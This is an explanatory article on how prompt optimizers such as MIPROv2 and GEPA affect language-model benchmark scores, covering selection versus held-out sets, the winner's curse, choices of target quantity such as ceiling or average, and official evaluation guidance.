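# What a score from an optimized prompt measures: best-case and typical performance of language models

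## How prompts are optimized and why the score is ambiguous

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, the text that a person or program sends it. Researchers measure how good a model is at a task by giving it a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, and calculating the share it gets right. This score depends on the prompt as well as the model, because two instructions that mean the same thing to a person can lead to quite different answers. People used to look for good instructions by trial and error. A prompt optimizer is a program that automates the search by proposing prompts, scoring them on example questions and returning the best one it found. According to the documentation of DSPy, an open-source library that includes several optimizers, a typical run costs about two dollars and takes around ten minutes.

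Optimizing a prompt usually raises the score, but it is less clear what the higher score means about the model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows why with an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The model took the TREC test, which involves sorting questions into 50 categories by the kind of answer they require. With the instruction "Classify the question." it got about 37% right. It then rewrote its own instruction over 20 rounds. On the 16 questions used to decide which rewrites to keep, the final instruction scored about 68%, averaged over eight runs. On 600 other questions, the same instruction scored about 51%.

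All three scores are accurate, so each could reasonably be called the model's ability at this task. Even 51% may not be the most the model can do. When Hu and Tang wrote an instruction by hand that defines all 50 categories, the model got 54.5% of the 600 questions right without any search.

### Templates, pipelines and sets of questions

The instruction in that experiment was part of a prompt template, a fixed text with a slot for each test question. The TREC template also contained the list of 50 labels.

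The template is part of a pipeline, which is everything around the model that shapes its answers: templates, worked examples, tools, the number of calls to the model, and the rule that picks the final answer. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tuned a long pipeline for HotpotQA, a test whose questions need facts from more than one document. It runs a search, has the model summarize the results and write a second search query, and then asks for an answer. Small parts of a pipeline matter too. Hu and Tang's TREC program accepts the first line of a reply if it matches a label, and otherwise takes the last label anywhere in the reply. A stricter rule could lower the score even if the model and prompt stayed the same.

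The 16 questions in the TREC experiment were the selection set, the questions whose scores decide which prompt the optimizer keeps. Many papers call it a validation or development set. The 600 questions were the held-out set, which played no part in writing or choosing the prompt. Often the model that writes new prompts is also shown examples and mistakes from a pool of training questions. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) describe an optimizer they built at Amazon Web Services that keeps these sets separate. Their prompt-writing model never sees the selection questions, and they use the held-out questions only for the final report. They point out that the winning prompt's selection score runs too high, because it is the maximum over everything the search tried, and that the held-out score is free of this bias.

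Prompts that differ in performance may also get the same score on a small selection set. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts for checking whether a claim rests on its evidence each got 16 of 24 selection questions right, but their scores on 120 held-out questions differed by more than 8 points.

### One run, step by step

Hu and Tang's optimizer is among the simplest of these programs. It starts with the instruction "Classify the question." In each round, the model reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The four questions come from a separate pool of 256, so the model doesn't see the selection questions when it writes. The program then scores each version on the 16 selection questions, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Every round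 uses the same 16 questions.

Twenty rounds of four candidates, each tested on 16 questions, produce 1,280 scored answers. That is the search budget, the amount of searching an optimizer may do, which people count in candidates tried, model calls or tokens. Each selection question is worth about 6 points here, so a new instruction can replace the current one by getting one more question right, whether or not it is better in general.

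In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind showed a model earlier prompts with their scores and asked it for a better one. For PaLM 2-L, a Google model of the time, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." This prompt scored 80.2% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, compared with 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) described this loop in a general form that also covers pipelines with several prompts: propose prompts, score them on a batch of questions, update the search, repeat, and return the best. Their optimizer, MIPRO, is the ancestor of one of the two optimizers that the rest of this section uses as examples.

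### MIPROv2 and GEPA

MIPROv2 creates all its candidates before it starts searching. According to DSPy, it first runs training questions through the pipeline and keeps correctly answered ones as worked examples for the prompt. It then has a language model write a pool of instructions, based on a summary of the training data, a summary of the pipeline's code, some of the worked examples and a random tip such as "be creative". With these candidates fixed, it searches for the best combination of instruction and examples for each step of the pipeline.

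Trying every combination would take too much compute, so MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimization. It keeps a statistical model of how well each combination is likely to do, tries one that looks promising, and updates the model with the result. Each trial uses only a small batch of selection questions, 35 by default. Every few trials, MIPROv2 tests the combination with the best average on the full selection set, and at the end it returns whichever combination did best there. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this design, which is that the search can't use what it learns about good prompts to improve the prompts in the pool.

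GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, writes each new prompt by revising an earlier one, starting from what went wrong. DSPy's *Tutorial* on the method includes the log of a run with GPT-4.1 Mini on AIME, a US mathematics competition. The run used 45 older problems for training, another 45 for selection, and the 30 problems of the 2025 exam, each asked five times, as the held-out set. With the starting prompt, the model got 17 of the 45 selection problems right (37.8%) and 46.7% of the held-out answers.

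In the first round, the model solved two of the three training problems GEPA ran. GEPA then gave the transcripts, correct answers and full written solutions to GPT-5, a larger model, which wrote a much longer prompt. Some of the new prompt is general advice, such as finishing with a quick check. Much of it covers particular kinds of problem, including rearranging the digits of numbers in base 9 and finding numbers that are palindromes in both base 8 and base 10, apparently because GPT-5 had just read problems like these.

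A new prompt has to score higher than its parent on the same three problems. If it does, GEPA scores it on all 45 selection problems and adds it to a pool of candidates. The tutorial limited the run to about 560 scored answers, and each prompt that gets this far uses 51 of them, so the run could include roughly ten such prompts. GEPA's project page reports a rise from 46.6% to 56.6% for the same model and exam.

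GEPA also needs a rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite next. It finds the prompts that do best on each selection question, drops any that another candidate dominates, and picks one of the rest at random, with better odds for prompts that lead on more questions. Always rewriting the highest-scoring prompt tends to get the search stuck on one idea. In a comparison by Agrawal and colleagues on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average test score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the highest-scoring prompt.

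The two optimizers search differently, but both finish by returning the candidate with the highest score on the selection set. The prompts they return can perform very differently, even with the same model. Agrawal and colleagues measured GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on held-out questions from six tests and found 53.0% before optimization, 58.7% with MIPROv2 and 65.2% with GEPA.

### Three readings of the score

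A model's score with an optimized prompt may be higher or lower than its ceiling, the most the model can do under any prompt. An optimizer tries a few dozen prompts out of a practically endless supply, so the ceiling may be well above the best score it finds. The score used to select the prompt may also exceed the ceiling by luck. When a report gives only the optimized score, some readers will take it for the ceiling. There is a decent argument for this, because a right answer is evidence that the model can do the task, while a wrong one may only show that the prompt was bad. For example, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for a prompt that makes the model fail. Adding stray facts about honey and the Nile to an otherwise adequate instruction cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the failed replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting rule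 instead of an answer, and hardly anyone would call 10% the model's ability in mathematics.

Other readers will take the score as what a motivated user would get by trying several prompts and keeping the one that seems best. This is plausible, since a run costs two dollars. According to GEPA's *use cases* page, Google's toolkit for building AI agents has a command that runs the optimizer, and a team at Microsoft AI used it to tune a prompt for filtering training data. But the Microsoft team had about 2,000 human labels to score its prompts against, while a person typing into a chat window usually has no selection set, tries perhaps three wordings and judges them by eye.

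The number may also be partly an artifact of the search. A selection score is the prompt's true accuracy plus some luck with the particular questions, so a program that keeps the highest-scoring prompt favors lucky ones. This probably explains most of the gap between 68% and 51% in the TREC experiment. The effect also appears in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), where the average gain across the 17 optimized prompts fell from 7.9 points on selection questions to 5.2 on test questions. Testing on held-out questions removes the luck but doesn't show what the remaining gain consists of. An instruction that explains the TREC categories gives the model information that "Classify the question." left out, so part of the rise from 37% to 51% may reflect how little the first prompt contained.

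### What a wrong number costs

How much this matters depends on who uses the score. Before a company releases a model, its safety team wants to know whether the model can do something dangerous. For that team, the serious error is a score that is too low, because the team could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the skill, and after the release someone who searches longer could find a prompt that elicits it.

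Some early coding experiments by Agrawal and colleagues suggest how large such a miss could be. GPT-4o wrote code for a new type of AMD processor that used on average 4% of the chip's vector capacity, even with up to ten rounds of correction. With a single prompt from GEPA, the same setup reached 27%. The 27% is a poor forecast for new tasks, because GEPA had searched on the same tasks it was scored on, and its feedback could include passages from technical manuals. This would matter less to a safety team, since the code runs fast however the prompt was found. But a score that is too high is also harmful, because it leads to unnecessary delays and restrictions on a model.

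A company choosing between two models mostly wants to know which will do better with the prompts it will actually use. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared six models under the standard prompts of HELM, a public benchmark suite from Stanford, and under four other prompting methods. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1% with the standard prompt, but GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2% when each model used its best method. A company that plans to tune its prompts would therefore pick the wrong model for this task if it relied on the standard leaderboard. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that scores from unoptimized prompts can mislead. A company whose staff will type plain instructions could make the opposite mistake by relying on optimized scores. The distinction between plain and optimized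 prompts isn't sharp, either, because a simple instruction can do nearly as well as an optimizer. Across all models and tests in the study by Aali and colleagues, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning averaged 66.2%, and optimized prompts averaged 66.3%.

A scientist who misreads a score can publish a false finding that other people build on. Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen3 8B solved 27% of AIME 2025 with the starting prompt, 20% with MIPROv2's prompt and 32% with GEPA's. Much of that spread could be noise, since the exam has only 30 problems, but a paper that reported just one of the three scores would leave readers with a different impression of what a model of this size can do, depending on which score it was. Claims about why a prompt works are at least as easy to get wrong. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an optimizer that added mathematical tips to an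 AIME prompt. Accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7% on the training questions, but on the selection questions the new prompt scored 50.2%, slightly below the original's 51.1%. Anyone who had looked only at the training questions would have concluded that the tips help the model with mathematics.

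## Choosing the quantity the score should estimate

An evaluator has to know what an optimized score should estimate to judge whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians call this target quantity the estimand, and the score is only evidence about it. "The most the model can do" and "what a motivated user would get" describe targets loosely. To turn either into a number, an evaluator has to decide which prompts count and how to combine the model's accuracy across them.

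An invented example shows how much these decisions matter. Suppose a task has ten templates. Model A's true accuracies under them are 50, 52, 54, 55, 56, 58, 60, 62, 65 and 78%. Model B gets 64% with every template. A is worse than B under eight templates, slightly better under one and much better under the last.

A single accuracy figure can estimate two kinds of "true accuracy". *New Report* (2026), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduces its publication AI 800-3, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The report notes that two models can differ significantly on one but not on the other. In the formulas below, a(p) is generalized accuracy with template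 p, because a prompt is only useful if it works on new questions.

### The candidate quantities

The average-prompt score is the mean accuracy over a stated collection of n reasonable prompts:

average = (a(p₁) + a(p₂) + … + a(pₙ)) / n

Model A averages 59.0% and model B 64%, so B ranks higher. The formula gives every template the same weight, which makes sense only if the templates are interchangeable versions of one request. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a strict test for this, requiring variants to share the same task, question text, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that asks for a single letter would therefore belong in separate collections. If an evaluator mixes them, the average depends mostly on how many of each kind the collection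 happens to contain.

Quantiles describe how accuracy varies across templates, which an average doesn't show. The quantile Q(q) is the lowest accuracy x such that at least a share q of the templates score x or less. Model A's median, Q(0.5), is 56%, and its 90% quantile is 65%. Its 95% quantile is the maximum, 78%, because the collection has only ten templates. Estimating quantiles near the extremes requires about a hundred prompts, and the quantiles describe the accuracy real users get only if the prompts resemble what those users write.

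The ceiling is the highest true accuracy under any prompt or pipeline in a stated set S:

ceiling = max a(p) over all p in S

If S contains only the ten templates, A's ceiling is 78% and B's is 64%. The ceiling depends heavily on which prompts S includes. Without the last template, A's ceiling would be 65%. If S allowed any prompt, it would include one that contains the answers, and the ceiling would be 100%. Adding prompts to S can raise the ceiling but never lower it. When S is practically endless, the true accuracy of any prompt in it is a lower bound on the ceiling, but no amount of sampling gives an upper bound.

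The motivated-user score is the expected accuracy for a person who makes k attempts at a prompt and keeps the one they judge best. If p* is the prompt they keep, then:

motivated-user score = E(a(p*))

If the user always identifies the best template they have tried, this is the expected maximum of k accuracies. There are 120 ways to draw three different templates from the ten. The 78% template is the best in 36 of these draws, the 65% template is the best in another 28, and so on down to the single draw whose best is 54%. The average over all 120 draws is 66.4%, so model A is the better choice for a user who tries three prompts. With two attempts the average is 63.4%, and model B is better. With one attempt the expected maximum equals the average-prompt score, and with all ten it equals the ceiling.

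Users don't judge perfectly, though. Someone who keeps one of their prompts at random gets 59.0% on average, no matter how many they tried. A user who tries three and keeps one at random whenever they fail to spot the best has to spot it about 68% of the time for A to match B. This quantity therefore depends on which prompts such people write, how many they try and how well they judge them. "Estimating what users get" covers the evidence on all three.

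Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, proposed a combined score that rewards a high maximum and penalizes a large gap between the maximum and the average:

combined score = (1 − (max − average)) × max

It uses the same collection of paraphrases for both parts. Model A gets (1 − 0.19) × 0.78, or 63.2%, and B gets 64%. Under this formula, a model can improve and still lose points. If A's accuracy on its best template rose from 78% to 100% while the other nine stayed the same, its combined score would fall to 61.2%. The combined score also isn't an accuracy that any user would experience. It may help with drawing up a shortlist, but it is a poor target for an evaluation.

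| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average-prompt score | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| Median | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| 90% quantile | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| Best of two attempts, perfect judgment | 63.4 | 64.0 |
| Best of three attempts, perfect judgment | 66.4 | 64.0 |
| Ceiling over the ten templates | 78.0 | 64.0 |
| Combined score | 63.2 | 64.0 |

### The case for letting the purpose decide

Gaps like model A's do occur. When Mizrahi and colleagues ran their study, most benchmarks tested every model with a single instruction per task. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand. This left an average of 240 wordings per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. They tested up to 16 open models on 100 questions per wording, which produced about 6.5 million answers. They also tested models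 on 14 other tasks with wordings written by people and ran a small test of four OpenAI models, for a total of 39 tasks and 20 models.

On an LMENTRY task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with a maximum score of 0.74, but they averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 over all the wordings. Luck in picking the best wording can't explain a gap this large, since the standard error of a score of 0.74 on 100 questions is about 0.04. A developer who found the right wording would have had a usable model, but most people who typed their own request would have seen it fail.

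The models' rankings also changed with the wording. On 15 of the 25 tasks, the study found two wordings that ranked the models in largely opposite orders. But 240 wordings make more than 28,000 pairs, so the most extreme pair will show much more disagreement than is typical. Agreement across all wordings is a fairer measure. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard.

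Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that the metric should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A developer who builds one application puts every user's text into the same template, so the maximum matters, provided that a test on new questions confirms it. A company presenting a new model should report the average, because its customers will phrase their requests in many ways. They intended the combined score for someone choosing a single model for many uses, as in a chatbot.

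The models in this study are now several generations old, so its numbers are out of date. The argument doesn't depend on them, since model A would still beat model B for one purpose and lose for another even if A's spread were much smaller. But it needs correcting for optimized prompts, because the maximum over 200 paraphrases isn't the model's ceiling. Paraphrases all say roughly the same thing, so no collection of them would include the long instructions that GEPA writes.

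### Estimating many templates at once

Testing 100 templates on every question takes 100 times as many model calls as testing one, but estimating the average score across templates takes fewer. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random wording for each question, so that a single pass through the test gave an unbiased estimate of the average, and repeated this 20 times to reduce the noise. The benchmark's original instruction scored higher than this average in 72.5% of cases, which suggests that a benchmark's own prompt poorly represents a typical one.

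Quantiles are harder to estimate because they require an accuracy for each template. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that estimates them for 100 templates using about as many answers as two single-prompt evaluations. With 1,000 questions, that means 2,000 answers for 100,000 possible pairs of template and question. PromptEval spreads the answers evenly, so that each template gets about 20 and each question about two.

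Twenty answers say little on their own. For a template with a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error would be about 11 points, and a list of 100 such scores would show a wide spread even if all the templates were equally good. PromptEval therefore fits a statistical model from educational testing, where examiners face the same problem when students answer different questions. It gives each template i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that:

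probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

A template that happened to get hard questions is no longer penalized for them. Estimating 100 qualities and 1,000 difficulties separately from so few answers would still be unreliable, so PromptEval can predict them from features such as a numerical summary of the template's text or the subject of the question. It then fills each empty cell with the predicted probability of a correct answer, averages each row, and computes the quantiles of the 100 estimated accuracies.

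Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 5% quantile as what someone unfamiliar with prompting would get, the median as typical performance and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve. These labels are convenient but depend on the choice of templates. If one researcher wrote all 100, the bottom five are the ones that scored lowest among that researcher's templates, and they may not resemble a beginner's prompts. The formula also assumes that a template which helps on one question helps on all of them. That may be reasonable for paraphrases but is less so for an optimized prompt that contains tips for one type of problem.

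### Whether accuracy really varies this much

If every model behaved like model B, all these quantities would be equal and the choice between them wouldn't matter. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that many models are closer to B than earlier studies suggested, and that much of the apparent variation comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and scored the replies in two ways. Conventional scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, or extracts an answer from the text by a fixed rule. The alternative uses a second language model to judge, given the question, whether the reply matches the correct answer.

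The difference was large for Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings of four open models under different templates also became more consistent, and their average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional program could already recognize equivalent expressions, and the rankings were about equally stable under both methods.

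One worry about this reply is that the judge is also a language model with a prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), when researchers reworded the judges' instructions, one judge picked the same response on 8 of 10 questions and another on 7 of 10. But that test used only ten questions, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against a known one. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results with a different judge, and people who checked a sample of the answers largely agreed with it.

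In those human checks, the verdict on the model's answer differed between some of the 12 templates for 27% of the questions, and for 48% of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The average scores stay stable because the gains and losses mostly cancel out over a whole test, but when a user asks one important question, the wording can still affect whether the answer is correct.

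Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, give the clearest example of a scoring failure. Their scoring program took the first character of a reply as the answer. When they asked five small open models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, the replies began with words such as "Let" or "First", and measured accuracy fell by 72% to 88%. Qwen-2.5-7B dropped from 89.7% to 10.4%. Searching the same replies for a stated final answer raised its score to 71.0%. When they instead added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and had the model choose one letter, the score returned to 89.6%.

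Large differences remained between their other prompts. On SST-2, a test of whether a film review is positive or negative, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 for Mistral-7B. Some of this may be another scoring problem, since the largest gap, 92 points, was for a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length. If a scorer misses answers given later in the response, an optimizer could gain dozens of points just by finding a prompt that makes the model put its answer first. Evaluators should fix scoring problems before they interpret any spread across prompts.

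Results for larger and more recent models depend on what changes in the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests while keeping their meaning. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, but the worst change to individual words, such as typos or odd spacing, lowered it by 6.5 points. For each of the six open models they tested, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by no more than about 1.2 points. Paraphrasing had a larger effect on GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points to it and 9.3 to word-level changes, although they ran it with minimal reasoning.

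A single alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in correctness came from some questions being harder and how much came from differences between versions of the same question. The second source made up as much as half of the total for some models. The researchers ran each version only once, so this share includes any randomness in a model's answers to an identical prompt.

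Open-ended tasks are a separate case because they have no answer key. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine creatures from another planet and scores how far these depart from life on Earth. Six wordings of the prompt differed in little more than "imagine" versus "envision" or "alien planet" versus "alien world", yet the correlations between the resulting model rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Part of the disagreement is noise, since each model gave only ten responses per new wording. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variation in the originality of ideas but only 4% of the variation in their number. Sensitivity to the prompt therefore depends on what the evaluator scores, even for the same replies.

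The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different collections of prompts. On tests with known answers and a sensible scorer, machine-written paraphrases change the accuracy of most recent models by around a point, so the average, the median and the best of three attempts would be nearly the same. If the standard deviation were half a point, the best of three random templates would beat the average by only about 0.4 points. But prompt optimizers can produce more than paraphrases. Hu and Tang's handwritten TREC instruction beat the bare one by about 17 points because it explained what the categories meant. When the collection includes prompts that add information or change how the model approaches the task, the choice of target quantity can still determine which model wins.

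### Official guidance

Two government documents from 2026 tell evaluators to settle the objective before they design the test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the first, a draft called AI 800-2 that the agency released for comment on January 30. Its voluntary practices start with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, then cover running the evaluation and reporting results. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should begin by documenting what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results.

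The draft also recognizes that the average isn't always the right target. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes it as saying that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior." The comment also lists the draft's four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization. These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison simple, but optimizing performance may require a different prompt for each model. An evaluator needs to know what the result is for before choosing between them.

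The Princeton researchers wanted a fifth principle, reliability. In their tests of 14 leading models working as agents, accuracy rose steadily over about two years but reliability barely improved, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could still make an agent fail. None of the quantities above fully captures reliability. For example, Model B scores 64% with every template, but it could be answering a different 64% of the questions correctly each time.

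The second document, *Best Practice* (2026), deals with prompts more directly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published it in July on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *Best Practice* says the purpose of an evaluation "shapes every decision that follows". Scoring rules should always be the same for all models, but prompts need to be the same only for some purposes. If the goal is to learn what a model is capable of, a prompt that suits the model badly reveals little.

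The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines elicitation as bringing out a model's capabilities to the level relevant to the question. Many people take the term to mean a search for the upper limit, but the Network recommends elicitation even for measuring typical performance, because a badly configured test can understate what ordinary users would get.

It recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk assessment. Which prompt counts as the worst case depends on the risk. For a medical chatbot it is the prompt under which the model does worst, but for a model that might help someone build a weapon it is the prompt under which the model does best, so the relevant figure is best-case performance. Mean accuracy is an average over questions, not prompts, so an evaluator interested in typical performance still has to choose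 a collection of prompts.

Whichever target they choose, evaluators should report results on held-out questions. The document calls not doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploration and tuning sets usually matters more. On a benchmark of 100 questions, this split would give the final score a standard error of around 10 points for a model that gets 60% right.

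### Matching purposes to quantities

The table below lists a proposed target for each common purpose, and later sections test these choices. It also includes the procedure score, which is the expected accuracy, on new questions, of the prompt a given optimizer returns at a given search budget. "Estimating what the search delivers on new questions" defines this score formally. None of the quantities in the table has a definite value until the evaluator specifies the details in the last column.

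| Purpose | Proposed target quantity | What the evaluator has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a model stays below a risk threshold | Ceiling | The prompts, tools and number of calls available to someone who wants to misuse the model |
| Choose a model for a product with one tuned prompt | Procedure score | The optimizer, the search budget and the kind of questions the product will face |
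| Choose a model for people who write their own prompts | Motivated-user score, or the average-prompt score if they try only once | Whose prompts, how many attempts and how well people judge the results |
| Promise a minimum quality to nearly all users | A low quantile, such as 5% | A large collection of prompts like those users write |
| Claim that one model is generally better than another at a task | Average-prompt score, with quantiles to show the spread | A collection with the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring |
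| Claim that a model is able to do a task at all | Ceiling, with one prompt's held-out accuracy as evidence for a lower bound | What information and tools the prompt or pipeline may supply |

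## How much of the gain is luck in the search

A search selects a prompt partly because it got lucky on the examples used to compare prompts, so its score on those examples overstates how well it performs. That score can still be below the best the model could achieve, because the search doesn't try every prompt and may miss better ones.

### Why the winning score runs high

Suppose an optimizer scores a fixed set of candidate prompts on the same selection set. Each score is the prompt's true accuracy plus an error, which would average out to zero over many selection sets. A score is therefore unbiased if nobody uses it to choose the prompt. But the highest score is always at least as high as the score of the truly best prompt, and that prompt's score averages out to its true accuracy. It follows that:

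E(highest score) ≥ highest true accuracy

If a worse prompt can outscore the best one by luck, the highest score in the search is, on average, higher than the best prompt's true accuracy. Otherwise the two are equal on average. The winning prompt is at most as accurate as the best one, so its score overstates its own accuracy by at least as much on average. This bias is called the winner's curse. A prompt's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the held-out set.

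For a set of equally good prompts, a short formula gives the expected inflation:

expected inflation ≈ κ × √(a(1 − a)/n) × √(1 − r)

Here a is the true accuracy, n is the number of selection questions, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per prompt. The last factor accounts for errors that the prompts share, and r is the fraction of the error variance that comes from these shared errors. For example, if the selection set happens to contain unusually easy questions, every prompt scores too high.

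If 16 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60% and are scored on 100 questions, the standard error of each score is 4.9 points, and κ for 16 draws is about 1.77. If the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by 8.7 points on average, so it averages nearly 69% even though no prompt is better than the others. If the prompts share half of the error variance, the expected inflation is 6.1 points. The shared error doesn't affect which prompt wins, and it averages out over many selection sets, but it remains in the score of any single run.

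| Selection questions | Expected inflation, independent errors | Expected inflation, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| 256 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The number of prompts matters less than the number of questions. With 100 questions and independent errors, going from 16 prompts to 100 raises the expected inflation from 8.7 points to 12.3. Real differences in accuracy between prompts reduce the inflation. If one of the 16 prompts had a true accuracy of 80% and the rest 60%, the better prompt would nearly always score highest, and the expected inflation would be well under a point.

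The problem is much older than prompt optimization. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a program for matching refugees to cities in which no policy could beat random assignment. A common method, which uses a predictive model both to choose a policy and to evaluate it, still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%. Splitting the data doesn't reliably fix this method, because nobody can observe how a refugee would have done in a different city. Prompts are easier to check, since an evaluator can run any prompt on new questions.

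In early work on prompt optimizers, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that their optimized prompts often had training accuracy 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy. By default they had no validation set, so the optimizer chose prompts by their scores on the training questions, some of which it also showed to the model writing the prompts. Some of the gap may therefore come from prompts that fit those questions too closely. Yang and colleagues argued that this does little harm if all prompts overfit to a similar extent, because the prompt with the highest training accuracy is then still a good choice. In two trials with a validation set, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. This is a reasonable defense of choosing prompts by training accuracy, but it doesn't make that accuracy a good estimate of performance on new questions.

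### Why the same score can be too low

The true accuracy of the prompt that an optimizer returns is usually below the ceiling. If the shortfall is the ceiling minus the returned prompt's true accuracy, then on average:

selection score = ceiling + inflation − shortfall

Suppose a search tries only the 16 prompts with a true accuracy of 60%, while the best possible prompt, which nobody tried, would reach 75%. If the errors are independent, the search's highest score is 68.7% on average. This overstates the selected prompt's true accuracy by 8.7 points and understates the best possible accuracy by 6.3 points. We can't tell from the selection score alone which error is larger.

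Hu and Tang ran their optimizer on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller relative of the 7B model. With the starting instruction, the smaller model got 10.5% on TREC. When it rewrote its own instruction and chose among the rewrites with 16 questions, the final selection score averaged about 41.5%, but accuracy on held-out questions was only about 24%. When a 14B model wrote the instructions and the selection set had 256 questions, the 1.5B model got about 43% of the held-out questions right. So 41.5% greatly overstated the accuracy of the prompts the first search found, but it was probably still below what the model could reach with the best possible prompt. The 43% result is too close to 41.5% to show this by itself, but there's no reason to think the second search found the best possible prompt.

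Agrawal and colleagues found an even larger shortfall on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini. When MIPROv2 could change only the instructions, its prompt scored 38% on the test questions, the same as the starting prompt. GEPA's prompt scored 69%. Anyone who had run only the MIPROv2 search might have concluded that better instructions don't help on this task.

Held-out questions remove the inflation, but the search may still have missed better prompts, so a held-out score supports only a lower bound on the ceiling, after allowing for sampling error. If one prompt gets 60% of 600 held-out questions right, the standard error is 2 points, and an evaluator can be about 95% confident that the ceiling is at least 56.7%. This works only if the evaluator chose the prompt before seeing any held-out scores. Testing 20 prompts on the held-out set and reporting the best score would reintroduce the winner's curse.

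A failed search is much weaker evidence about the upper limit. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, one of seven alternative prompts solved every held-out question that any of the seven solved, so choosing the best of the seven separately for each question wouldn't have beaten that prompt. A different kind of prompt could still do better.

### A model of one round

Real optimizers write new prompts in each round, some better than others, rather than choosing from a fixed set of equally good ones. Hu and Tang model a single round of their optimizer, in which several rewrites are candidates to replace the current instruction. Each rewrite has a true effect, the amount it would raise or lower accuracy on new questions. These effects have a standard deviation of s across rewrites.

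The measured effects also contain two kinds of error. One is common to all the rewrites, because the program compares them with the same current instruction on the same questions. The other is specific to each rewrite and has a standard deviation of e. The winner's lead is its measured advantage over the average rewrite in the round, and the model predicts how much of it is real:

real share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

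Breeders use the same formula to predict how much of the advantage of selected animals will appear in their offspring. The rest of the lead is luck, and its expected size is:

expected luck = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

In several of the TREC experiments, s was about 7 points. Suppose e is also 7 points with 16 questions. With four rewrites, κ is about 1.03, so the winner leads the average rewrite by 10.2 points, and half of that lead is luck. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.75 points, and only about 0.4 points of the lead are luck.

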